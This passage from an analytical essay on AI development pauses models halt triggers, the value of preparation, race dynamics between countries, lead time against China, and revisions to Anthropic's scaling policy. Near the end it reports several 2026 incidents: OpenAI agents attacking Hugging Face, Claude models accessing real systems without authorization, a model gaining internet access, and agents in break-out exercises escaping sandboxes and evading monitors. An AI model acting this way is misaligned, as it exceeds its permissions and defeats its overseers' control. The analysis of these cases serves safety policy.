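The lag includes time for investigations as well as the legal process. METR's investigation of Anthropic, for example, took 11 weeks. If the trigger relies on tests of public models, the lag also includes the time by which developers' internal models are ahead. Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress write that companies appear to use their best models internally for weeks to months before releasing them. A two-month lead would lower the trigger by about 30 percent at a four-month doubling time.

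A government can act faster if it already has the legal power. Fortune (2026) reports that export controls stopped all access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks. Congress did not need to pass a law about those models first. Hammond suggests using another existing law, the Defense Production Act, to let companies coordinate delays without violating antitrust rules. He considers this the best option because he expects time to be short.

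### What preparation is worth

Preparation can make waiting a better choice than halting now. In the running example, the holder estimates the danger at 30 percent, and halting now means a loss of 10. At a survival chance of 70 percent, waiting has an expected loss of 11.1, so halting is better. If preparation raises the survival chance to 90 percent, the expected loss from waiting falls to 5.7. Preparation is therefore worth up to 4.3, or 43 percent of the loss from halting.

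Smaller improvements may be worth nothing to a holder who is ready to halt. Raising the survival chance from 50 to 70 percent would not change the decision, since the holder should halt now in both cases. Waiting becomes worthwhile only above 74 percent, and each percentage point beyond that is worth 0.27. But a government that cannot yet agree to halt has to wait anyway, so the same increase from 50 to 70 percent would be worth 5.4 to it.

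The value of preparation also depends on the estimated danger:

| Probability of danger | Best expected loss if s is 70% | Best expected loss if s is 90% | Value of raising s from 70% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 10% | 3.7 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 30% | 10 | 5.7 | 4.3 |
| 50% | 10 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| 60% | 10 | 10 | 0 |

If s were 70 percent, someone who puts the danger at 5 percent and someone who puts it at 30 percent would disagree about halting today, but both should be willing to put resources into preparation. Someone who puts the danger at 60 percent would gain nothing from better chances of halting next month, because the halt should start now.

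Preparation seems cheap compared with a long halt. The Institute for Progress wants Congress to give at least $84 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. If a halt cost $100 billion, raising its survival chance from 70 to 90 percent would be worth up to $43 billion in the running example, about 500 times that budget. This doesn't show that the budget would buy such an improvement, but even a small contribution to one could justify the expense.

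Preparation can also reduce the loss from a halt. For example, better ways to verify how others use AI chips could spare governments from shutting down whole data centers. The Institute for Progress says that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world work on such methods. Suppose an unprepared halt causes a loss of 20 and has a 70 percent survival chance. Waiting is then the best choice, with an expected loss of 13.2. If preparation cuts the loss from a halt to 10 and raises the survival chance to 90 percent, the expected loss falls to 5.7, so preparation is worth 7.5.

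Trials can show whether the money is improving the fallback. In Tewari's model of companies adopting AI, a pilot is better than waiting only if the capability it builds is worth more than the pilot costs, however great the uncertainty. The Institute for Progress proposes a trial that could meet this standard. Teams would run small AI clusters under mock agreements and win prizes for breaking an agreement undetected or for proving that another team had broken one. A verification method that failed in this contest would be a poor basis for a treaty, and governments would learn this while they still had time to replace it.

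### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In late July 2026, about a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It warns that automated AI research could outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

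The letter calls for preparation, not for a slowdown now. It argues that society "may need the option to buy time", that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the tools to slow everyone together do not yet exist. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces the text with 1,224 signatures, and the total later passed 1,300. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and their companies endorsed it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman saying "we may have to pace" development to give society time to adapt.

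The letter is about having the option to slow down, not about using it, so people with very different views of the danger could sign it. Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that having no plan for one would be negligent. Drake Thomas of Anthropic signed it and estimated a roughly 40 percent chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction. In the running example, preparation has value whether the estimate is low or 40 percent.

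Some critics think preparation alone is no longer enough. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argued after the Hugging Face attack that nobody at a frontier company should be working to make models more capable. Nate Soares of MIRI welcomed the letter's admission that society may need to buy time, but thought it understated the danger. He also doubted that the measures it proposed for that time, such as better security and oversight, would help against superintelligent machines. If he is right, preparation could keep a halt possible without making it any safer to resume training.

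The letter does not define a trigger. It does not specify what pace would be dangerous, who would measure it, or what evidence would justify speeding up again. thezvi defends the vagueness as necessary to attract signatures, and it probably was. But governments could build all the tools the letter requests and still spend months arguing over whether to use them. If capability doubles every four months, it would grow by 68 percent during a three-month argument.

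In a September statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI called on AI companies to set up a shared pacing framework immediately and to work together until progress on safety had "demonstrably surpassed" progress on capability. This is a possible condition for ending restraint, but applying it would require a common measure of both kinds of progress.

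### If-then thresholds

The Institute for Progress tries to turn the letter's request into a two-part rule. Experts would first identify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to create severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power from that research to other work, such as serving customers, developing new applications, making models safer or helping society withstand AI-related harm. Under this rule, progress might still be much faster than it is today.

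Conditional rules can appeal to people who disagree about the future. Suppose crossing the threshold would lead to a loss of 10. Someone who thinks there is only a 5 percent chance of crossing it expects to lose 0.5 under the rule. Someone who thinks the threshold is close gets protection when it seems most necessary. The Institute for Progress hopes that specific thresholds will allow such compromises, but it does not propose any numbers. The two sides could agree on the principle and then have the same argument about where to set the threshold.

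It also leaves governments considerable discretion, since crossing a threshold would only make officials consider moving resources. The institute values the guidelines mainly as a planning exercise. Discretion helps if the measurement is wrong, but deliberation adds to the lag. One compromise is to take a small, reversible step automatically and then deliberate. In the earlier example of a halt that the holder can lift, the first stage costs 3 and gives the holder a month to decide whether to spend the other 7.

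Its policy recommendations must also meet five criteria. They should address only serious and irreversible harms, avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, impose little burden or be useful even if the risks turn out to be small, avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage, and not create a regulator that is likely to misuse its power. The third criterion means that skeptics give up little by supporting the option. The fifth matters because an option to restrain AI could itself be dangerous.

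### Building the brakes and limiting their misuse

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues more broadly for "building the brakes", meaning that society should be able to restrain AI development if stronger evidence shows this is necessary. He argues that people who accept that unrestrained AI could destroy humanity, but oppose any ability to restrain it, have no plan for surviving if restraint proves necessary. He thinks a large coalition of countries could probably prevent dangerous development for at least a few years, mainly by controlling chips.

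A plan to pause AI development also needs conditions for resuming it. Carlsmith prefers reassessing safety at each new level of development to a single pause that suddenly ends. He also criticizes demands for near-certainty before development resumes, because other risks continue during the wait, as in Binder's and Bostrom's models. In an idealized comparison based on his rough figures for those risks, another year of delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on whose interests count.

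Carlsmith worries most that restraint could concentrate power. Within a country, a regulator can approve AI systems without building or controlling them, just as aviation regulators certify planes without making them. No neutral body does this job between rival powers, so the countries that enforce the limits might also end up controlling the most advanced AI. Finding secret research on better algorithms could require surveillance that he considers very frightening in itself. He also warns that badly designed restraint could cause a backlash without improving safety, or give authoritarian states an advantage.

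How serious this objection is depends on what kind of misuse people fear. One fear is that preparation would tempt a government to halt when the evidence shows no danger. Suppose preparation is worth 4.3, as in the running example, the evidence shows no danger in 70 percent of cases, and each unnecessary halt does 10 units of harm. Preparation would still be worthwhile unless the government halted in more than about 61 percent of the cases without evidence of danger. Another fear is a permanent seizure of power. If preparation added more than a 4.3 percent chance of an abuse as harmful as the catastrophe, it would do more harm than good even if it cost nothing. Only the added chance counts, because AI development without restraint could also concentrate power.

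Governments might also use a fallback too early because it is ready. A better chance of survival should make them wait longer, since it raises the trigger from 27 to 53 percent in the running example. A government that estimates the danger at 30 percent and halts as soon as its preparations are complete loses 10, while waiting has an expected loss of 5.7. Preparation that reduces the loss from halting has the opposite effect. If it also cut that loss from 10 to 4, the trigger would fall to about 29 percent, and the same government would be justified in halting immediately.

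Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies, requiring transparency and giving emergency powers an end date. These safeguards can make abuse less likely, but some also make the fallback slower or less secure. If an end date lowered the survival chance from 90 to 80 percent, the expected loss in the running example would rise from 5.7 to 8.4, removing more than half the value of preparation. Keeping the monitoring permanent and putting an end date only on the power to halt could limit this loss. Inspectors could then keep working if the power lapsed, and a legislature could restore it without rebuilding the system from scratch.

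## How rivals change the value of waiting

The earlier calculations mostly assumed a holder with no competitors. Competition pushes a country to deploy a powerful AI system sooner, because a rival may deploy first. But it also pushes the country to delay using a fallback, such as a halt on training, because the country stays in the race for as long as it waits.

In the running example, a halt causes a loss of 10 and prevents an expected loss of 30. Suppose a rival keeps training, so a halt by one country removes only 40 percent of the danger. The halt then prevents an expected loss of 12, barely more than the loss it causes, and the now-or-never trigger rises from 10 to 25 percent. If falling behind the rival adds another 5 to the loss from halting, the trigger rises to 37.5 percent, and a country that estimates the danger at 30 percent should not halt alone. If the rival would cause the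 same catastrophe anyway, no estimate of the danger would justify a halt by one country. If both countries halted, the original numbers would apply again.

This kind of delay is unrelated to the option value of waiting, because it would be just as attractive if no new evidence were coming.

### Why rivals rush and why they sometimes hold back

Pre-emption means acting early so that a rival cannot act first. If two firms can make the same investment and the first one gets all the profit, each wants to move just before the other. The value of waiting disappears, and a firm invests as soon as the project is even slightly profitable.

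Weeds (2002), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, shows that rivals can also have the opposite effect. In her model, two firms decide when to start research on the same patent, whose value changes unpredictably. Each firm pays a fixed cost to start and then has a constant hazard rate of success. The first to succeed gets the patent, so starting first improves a firm's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it.

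Suppose that the interest rate is 4 percent, the patent's value has no upward trend and a volatility of 20 percent, and a firm doing research has a success hazard of 10 percent a year. Weeds's formulas then imply that a firm without rivals should start research when the patent is worth 2.8 times the cost of the research. With two competing firms, one starts when the patent is worth only about 1.6 times the cost, just above the 1.4 at which a firm without rivals would break even. The other starts when the patent is worth about 3.5 times the cost.

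With volatility of 40 percent, a lone firm should wait until the patent is worth about 5.2 times the cost, but two rivals can both hold back until it is worth about 9 times. They hold back because a firm that starts research makes waiting less valuable for its rival, which then starts sooner, and both end up in a patent race. Weeds compares them to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until someone breaks away near the finish.

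This restraint can be fragile. At the most tempting moment in the example, breaking away is worth almost as much as continuing to wait, with a gap of less than 1 percent. A firm that expects its rival to break away should go first, although both would then do worse than if they had both waited. Weeds finds that joint waiting is more likely when the prize is more uncertain and a head start is less decisive. The prize in AI is uncertain, which favors waiting, but a head start could be very decisive if the leading system rapidly improved itself.

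### The "suicide region"

Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, applies option games to a race between two countries for AGI. In this game, exercising the option means deploying AGI, and the game ends when one country does so. The payoffs are:

leader's payoff = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower's payoff = SπV − (1 − π)D

V is the value of a safe AGI, and π is the chance that the deployed system is safe. S is the follower's share of the prize, which Tan expects to be close to zero. I is the leader's investment, and D is the loss each country suffers if the system causes a global catastrophe.

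The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both payoffs. It therefore cancels out when Tan sets them equal to find the point at which a country is indifferent between leading and following:

V = I / [(1 − 2S)π]

Above this value, each country would rather deploy than let its rival deploy. D doesn't appear in the formula, so a worse catastrophe does not make either country more patient.

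Suppose I is 10, D is 100, π is 70 percent and the follower gets nothing. Countries then race to deploy once V exceeds about 14.3, but the leader's expected payoff is positive only above 57.1. Tan calls the range in between the suicide region. At a V of 40, for example, the leader's expected payoff is −12 and the follower's is −30. If D doubles to 200, the payoffs fall to −42 and −60, but leading is still better than following by 18. The upper end of the region also rises from 57.1 to 100, so a worse catastrophe widens the range in which countries deploy at an expected loss.

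Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a country that holds back can survive because its rival also holds back. The follower's payoff is then zero instead of −30, and a larger D does deter an attack.

### When waiting changes the risk

The catastrophe loss cancels out only if, as Tan assumes, a country's decision to wait "has no impact on the likelihood of global catastrophe". That assumption is reasonable if the rival is about to deploy an equally dangerous system regardless, but not if the rival might also wait.

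Using the same numbers, the table shows the value of V above which a country should deploy, assuming both countries get a payoff of zero if neither deploys.

| Chance that the rival deploys if this country waits | Deploy above this value if D is 100 | If D is 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| 90% | 18.6 | 22.9 |
| 50% | 35.7 | 57.1 |
| 0% | 57.1 | 100 |

The top row shows Tan's race and the bottom row shows the nuclear standoff. When V is 40 and D is 200, a country should wait if it thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival will hold back.

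Even a rival that is certain to deploy may do so later, after more safety research. Tan assumes that the chance of a safe system rises with research time. If three years of research have brought it to 70 percent, his formula gives about 80 percent after a fourth. If waiting delays the rival's deployment by a year, the follower's expected loss falls from 30 to 20, and the value at which this country should deploy doubles to about 28.6.

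The two countries may also differ in how safely they build AI. A country that considers its own system safer has an extra reason to deploy first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". An advantage of 5 percentage points would lower the deployment value from 14.3 to 7.1, and an advantage of 10 points would lower it to zero, so the country would deploy even a worthless system to keep its rival from going first. Conversely, a country that considers its rival 10 points safer should wait until V is 28.6. The danger is that both countries think they are the safer one, which would lead both to deploy earlier.

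Finally, an accident could hurt the country that deploys the system more than it hurts its rival. If the leader would lose 100 and the follower 60, the deployment value would rise to 31.4. Such unequal losses are implausible for human extinction, but quite plausible for a failure that damages the leader's own power grid or financial system. Tan acknowledges that the losses could differ and leaves that case for later work.

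### Warning shots and liability

Tan argues that a limited AI disaster, or "warning shot", would not by itself stop the race, although many people hope it would persuade countries to slow down. It would mainly raise estimates of D, which cancel out. If each country thought its own system was safer, a higher D would even increase the saviour premium and speed up the race.

This conclusion is too strong, because a disaster could also lower estimates of π, which makes countries more patient in Tan's formula. If π fell from 70 to 50 percent, the deployment value would rise from 14.3 to 20. A disaster could also make each country expect more restraint from the other, which would move them down the table. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show that incidents can lead a developer to stop for a while even with competitors close behind. But those pauses lasted days or weeks, so they are weak evidence that a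 warning shot would restrain countries close to AGI.

Tan's main remedy is a private liability that only the leader would bear, so it would not cancel out. The 2025 paper's formula for the required liability falls to zero when the winner takes everything, which is when the pressure to race is greatest. But the paper's own deployment values imply that the liability should equal D in that case. In the example, a liability of 100 would raise the deployment value from 14.3 to 57.1, the value at which the leader breaks even before counting the liability.

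The revised version, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026), sets the required liability at 2D. The paper counts both countries' losses, so deployment is worthwhile for them together only when V is at least 100. A liability of 200 makes the leader wait until V reaches 100.

Nobody could pay such a liability after an extinction, and Tan accepts that no country or company could post collateral worth twice the cost of global ruin. He suggests that developers put up money in advance and lose it if they deploy a system without independent safety certification. In his formula, they lose the money only if the system proves dangerous, which has a 30 percent chance in the example. If they were certain to lose it for uncertified deployment, a penalty of 60 would have the same effect as a liability of 200.

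Liability is more practical for companies under one government than for rival countries, since no regulator could force the United States or China to forfeit the money. Tan's other remedy is to share the prize. In the example, guaranteeing the follower about 43 percent of it would also raise the deployment value to 100. But the leader would have to keep that promise after gaining an enormous advantage, and the follower would have to believe in advance that the leader would keep it.

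### When mutual restraint is stable

Carlsmith argues that AI competition may resemble a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting no matter what the other does. Each player in a stag hunt does best by making the same choice as the other, whether that is to cooperate or defect.

In his example, two countries could build superintelligence. The chance of extinction is 50 percent if your country builds it first, 60 percent if the rival does, and 10 percent if both go slowly. If the rival is rushing, your country has a reason to rush too, because winning is safer and better for it than losing. But if the rival is going slowly, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk.

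Whether that is worth it depends on how much your country values leading the world afterward. Suppose it gives survival a value of 100 if it leads, 75 if power is shared and 50 if the rival leads. If both countries rush, each is equally likely to finish first. The expected payoffs for your country are:

| | Rival goes slowly | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Your country goes slowly | 67.5 | 20 |
| Your country rushes | 50 | 35 |

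With these values, mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, because neither country gains by changing course alone. Your country does better by going slowly if it sees more than about a 46 percent chance that the rival will do the same. But a widespread belief that the rival will cheat can be self-fulfilling.

If your country valued a world with shared power at less than about 56, rushing would be better whatever the rival did, and the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. Carlsmith also describes the opposite case, in which two rushed projects create more danger than one because their failures are partly independent. If the failures were fully independent and both projects had to succeed, the chance of survival would be 0.5 × 0.4 = 20 percent. If the rival rushed, rushing too would then be worth 15 and going slowly 20, so your country would do better to go slowly whatever the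 rival did.

False beliefs can remove this restraint. If your country wrongly thought that rushing alone carried only a 10 percent risk, it would expect a payoff of 90 and rush. Carlsmith warns that a government that dismisses the danger, or cares little about it, might not even want an agreement for everyone to slow down.

Tan cites a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon that also finds that cooperation is stable when the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first. He replies that their model describes countries before a race begins, while his describes a race in which the opponent is already accelerating. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether one side can still influence its rival's speed.

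Rivals must also expect restraint to last, because an agreement that both sides expect to collapse soon could collapse immediately. In Tan's game with a V of 40, deploying today has an expected payoff of −12, so a country should wait if it trusts its rival to keep waiting. But if it expects a race next month, on the same terms and with an even chance of coming second, waiting has an expected payoff of −21 and the country should deploy today.

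Better monitoring can help by showing that a rival is still far from being able to deploy. But Tan warns that it could also lead to a last-minute rush when a country that is behind learns that its rival is almost ready. He therefore wants governments to combine monitoring with a shared prize, so that coming second would be less disastrous.

### A lead as a limited stock of time

A country that cannot get an agreement may still be able to pause alone if it is ahead. Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead". The pause uses up the country's lead time, which Gan's model of takeoff treats as a deadline.

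The AI Futures Project estimated in August 2026 that American developers were four to eight months ahead of China's. It expects China to need a year to catch up after a US halt, which is longer than this gap because Chinese developers learn from American ones. Together, these estimates imply that China would progress at between a third and two thirds of its current speed without new American models to follow.

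ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives similar figures. It estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow the American lead. It compares Chinese developers to cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. They follow partly through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. They also copy proven methods and buy or smuggle American chips.

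tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, therefore separate what China can do with its own computing power, researchers and data from what it gets from the United States. They focus on distillation because it may contribute a great deal and American companies may be able to prevent much of it.

Other recent estimates of the current gap are close to these. *China's AI runs on American chips* (80,000 Hours) puts it at six and a half months across dozens of tests, and *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that it could grow to nine months. By contrast, *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (The Business Times, 2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence report that the best Chinese model trailed by only 3 percent on the LiveBench benchmark, down from 15 percent earlier in the year, though only three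 of the top 15 models were Chinese. The 3 percent gap is hard to convert into time, because a small difference in scores can take months to close.

How quickly a slowdown uses up the lead depends on its form. ChinaTalk expects limits on compute to shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. Each advance in capability takes several times as much compute as the last, so a developer that gives up half its compute loses much less than half its progress. If American companies instead kept training but held back each new model for six months, Chinese developers would also wait six months longer to learn from it, and the gap might hardly change. But a release delay does not reduce the danger from models that companies already use internally.

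### Spending a lead early or saving it

Suppose the United States could halt AI development for 12 months before China caught up. If it halts for nine months now, it has about three left for a more dangerous stage. If a month of safety work will be three times as valuable in a year as it is now, saving the months for later looks better.

But the lead may not last that long. Spies could steal a model or its algorithms, which would let China catch up even if the United States never paused. If the chance of losing the whole lead this way is 5 percent a month, a month of lead has a 54 percent chance of lasting a year, and saving it is worth 0.54 × 3 = 1.6 times as much as using it now. If the chance of loss is 10 percent a month, the lead has only a 28 percent chance of lasting a year, and saving the month is worth about 0.85 times as much as using it now. Saving and using the month are worth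 the same when the chance of loss is just under 9 percent a month.

An early slowdown can also protect the lead, because it gives spies less to steal. The AI Futures Project thinks that if American companies slowed their capability research while they improved security, the United States might have a larger lead when it mattered most. It also thinks that practicing restraint early would make it easier later. A government that plans to slow down later may change its mind, or AI may pass more dangerous milestones before everyone agrees that the planned starting point has arrived.

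Individual companies face the same choice but have less time. Carlsmith points out that if every developer races to build a lead that it can later use for safety, none may get far ahead. A company can also drop out of the race and publish safety research that helps the others, but its competitors will still create the danger it wanted to avoid.

A country that is ahead in AI may never use its lead to slow down. 80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, as saying that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China", so "every month counts". In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough to allow a slowdown, and nobody had a clear answer. She argues that fear of losing to China leads people to overreact to selective evidence of Chinese progress. If so, a larger lead may not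 make them more willing to slow down.

A government could reduce this problem by deciding in advance how much of its lead to keep. If it expects China to need 12 months to catch up and wants to keep a four-month reserve, it can halt for eight months. The AI Futures Project notes that the United States could speed up again if China seemed about to overtake it. The reserve would have to cover the time needed to notice China catching up and restart training, plus any error in the original estimate. If China needed only eight months to catch up, an eight-month halt would use up the whole lead.

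## Whether the holder will act when the trigger is reached

A government's plan to spend eight months of a 12-month lead on a halt is worthless if the government won't start the halt when the time comes, however secure the fallback is. To account for this risk in the trigger formula, the holder can multiply the survival chance, s, by the chance that it will act. If s is 90 percent before this adjustment, an even chance of acting lowers the trigger from 53 to about 17 percent, the same as an even chance of a warning. Holders who doubt that they will act later therefore have a reason to halt sooner.

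### One more short wait

*Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) describes someone who must skip one of the next four Saturday films to write a report. The films get better each week and are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to this person, so skipping the first is best. But the person has a present bias and counts any future loss at half its size. On the first Saturday, losing 3 today seems worse than losing 5 next week, which counts as only 2.5. Waiting looks better on the next two Saturdays for the same reason, so the person writes the report on the last one and misses the film worth 13.

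This is an example of time inconsistency, in which people abandon a plan when the time comes to carry it out, even though they have learned nothing new. Someone who foresees the problem would write the report on the second Saturday, knowing they would otherwise put it off until the fourth.

A fallback has no final Saturday to force a decision. Suppose that in the running example no new evidence is coming, the fallback has a 95 percent chance of surviving each month, and harm can occur only after it expires. Halting today loses 10. Halting next month loses 10 if the fallback survives and an expected 30 if it doesn't:

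0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 30 = 11

The holder should halt today, because its expected loss is 10 if it halts now and 11 if it waits a month. But a holder who counts future losses at 80 percent of their size treats the 11 as 8.8 and decides to wait. It faces the same choice the next month and waits again. Each delay adds only 1 to the expected loss, but the chance that the fallback has expired reaches 46 percent after a year and 71 percent after two. If the holder keeps postponing, its expected loss is 30, the same as if it had no fallback.

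A holder who foresees this behavior would accept a delay of one or two months, but would halt today rather than wait three.

Companies and governments can procrastinate even if nobody in them is impatient. Executives who order a halt must answer for the lost revenue within months, while the protection comes later and mostly benefits other people. Competitive pressure makes this worse. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the regulator can follow its speed limit without committing to it in advance, but their theorem doesn't include present bias.

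### When changing the trigger is justified

A holder that never changed its trigger would waste the evidence it had waited for. To tell a justified change from procrastination, the holder can imagine having the new evidence when it first set the trigger, without knowing how close it would later be to reaching it, and ask whether it would have accepted the change then.

The holder should identify what has changed and put it into the formula. Suppose better inspection tools raise the survival chance from 90 to 95 percent. The trigger then rises from 53 to 69 percent, and a holder who estimates the danger at 60 percent can justify waiting. If only the estimated danger has risen, from 30 to 60 percent, the trigger is still 53 percent and the holder should halt.

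Predictable changes are a poor excuse for revising the trigger. A company can expect its revenue to grow and its rivals to keep training, so its original trigger should already allow for both. The direction of the revisions also matters, because if each were equally likely to raise or lower the trigger, five in a row would all raise it only about 3 percent of the time.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

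Anthropic has documented in detail how it revised the triggers in its framework for managing catastrophic risks. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that general commitment.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) promises a delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until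 its own protections are at least as good as theirs. The policy promises no delay if a careless competitor is close behind, which is when a pause would most weaken Anthropic's position.

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. If it paused alone, developers with weaker protections could set the pace of AI development, and Anthropic could lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

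Anthropic (2026) gives further reasons in the accompanying announcement. It had found its capability thresholds far more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high. Stronger models were available before longer laboratory studies finished. Governments had acted slowly, and one company might be unable to achieve some of the planned safeguards alone. Anthropic could have defined those safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

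Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could require expensive safeguards or a pause. They still worry that dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible warning to governments, whereas a report that admits to high risk while justifying deployment would attract less attention. On balance, they prefer open revision to a promise that the company would not keep. They are less concerned about losing the commitment because they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and because a footnote in the old policy let the company relax its safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones.

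Others responded more harshly. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises worthless. In October, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin was still citing the change when he criticized the company. Amodei's reply, recorded in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, listed sacrifices such as delaying the Mythos model and filtering biological requests aggressively. These show a willingness to bear some losses for safety, but they do not restore the commitment to pause.

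Anthropic's reasons only partly pass the test for a justified change. Two years of ambiguous results are new evidence about how well thresholds work. But competition was predictable, and the first version of the policy, in 2023, already had an exception for an extreme case involving a reckless competitor.

Anthropic's changes to its thresholds for AI-accelerated research raise the question of whether a holder will revise a trigger as a model approaches it. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* previously had a lower threshold, at which a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and a higher one, at which it could dramatically speed up AI progress. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold but that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy kept only the higher threshold.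 In April, Anthropic specified that AI would have to double the rate of progress in overall capabilities, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. In July, version 3.4 added that the threshold would not be crossed if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if it would have been dramatically slower without AI.

All three changes favored a more demanding threshold. Anthropic describes the April change as a clarification, and in the July version it acknowledges that the threshold has been difficult to define. If each change were equally likely to go either way, all three would favor a more demanding threshold one time in eight, so the pattern alone is weak evidence of procrastination. It is still a good reason to ask Anthropic to justify each change separately.

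The April version also clarified that Anthropic remained free to pause in other circumstances, and by July the policy stated that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer, which allows a pause but doesn't require one. In November, Anthropic activated part of the policy shortly before its stock market listing, according to a Financial Times report summarized in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

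### The pauses of 2026

Both companies stopped some work in 2026. OpenAI gives its reasons for the summer pauses in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and describes the restart in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic describes its spring and summer measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In the table, RL stands for reinforcement learning.

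| Developer and date | Trigger | What stopped | Duration | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | RL environments (training tasks) were multiplying faster than staff could check them | Changes to RL environments in use | About a month | New review process and certification of repaired environments |
| OpenAI, July and August | Hugging Face attack and early evidence of Astra's cyber abilities | RL on models meant for deployment, and the largest planned run | Two weeks, with the largest run on hold until 28 August | Stronger isolation, monitoring and alignment requirements |
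| Anthropic, July and August | Claude models had accessed real computer systems during tests | External cyber tests and higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks for most RL, longer for some environments | Real-time monitoring and, for some environments, manual review |
| OpenAI, September | A research model gained limited internet access | RL and internal use of frontier models | 11 days, until 1 October | Repairs, blocked internet access and better monitoring and shutdown systems |
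| Anthropic, November | No incident, according to Amodei | Start of the next model's pre-training, the first stage of training | At least six weeks, still in effect in early December | Satisfactory progress on safety and security by January |

OpenAI acted quickly once it knew about a problem. According to its technical report, the Hugging Face attack took place on 11–13 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July. OpenAI immediately stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. Press Trust of India dates the September incident to the 20th, so OpenAI appears to have started the 11-day pause the same day.

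Anthropic took longer to discover its problem. Anadolu Agency reported that the incidents at Anthropic dated back to April, but the company found them only in July, after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to check. In September, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed such severe misalignment. A developer can be prepared to act on a trigger and still fail to notice that it has been reached. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic used the summer pauses to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the isolated environments in which it runs models. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by 31 August.

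Astra is a clearer case of a threshold that OpenAI had set in advance. On 7 August, the company slowed its work on the model because Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyber capabilities. Axios's *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that this may be the first time a frontier developer has committed to slowing one of its own models for that reason. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in a post that Astra had reached the threshold and judged in the same post that its safeguards were sufficient for release. The threshold led to more than three weeks of extra work, but OpenAI itself decided when that work was finished.

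OpenAI also held back a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the model's planned October release. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits. Shelving the release did not end the series, since OpenAI later published a system card for GPT-6.2 Astra.

In the break-out exercises during the September pause, OpenAI's agents found ways to escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. The Tribune quotes the company saying it had not found a route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This assurance is limited because routes that are harder to exploit may exist. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, about three weeks after it happened.

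### Why short pauses are weak evidence about long ones

These cases show that developers can interrupt valuable work within days when they see a specific fault and know how to fix it. A long halt would require much more of them, even if their attitude to risk stayed the same.

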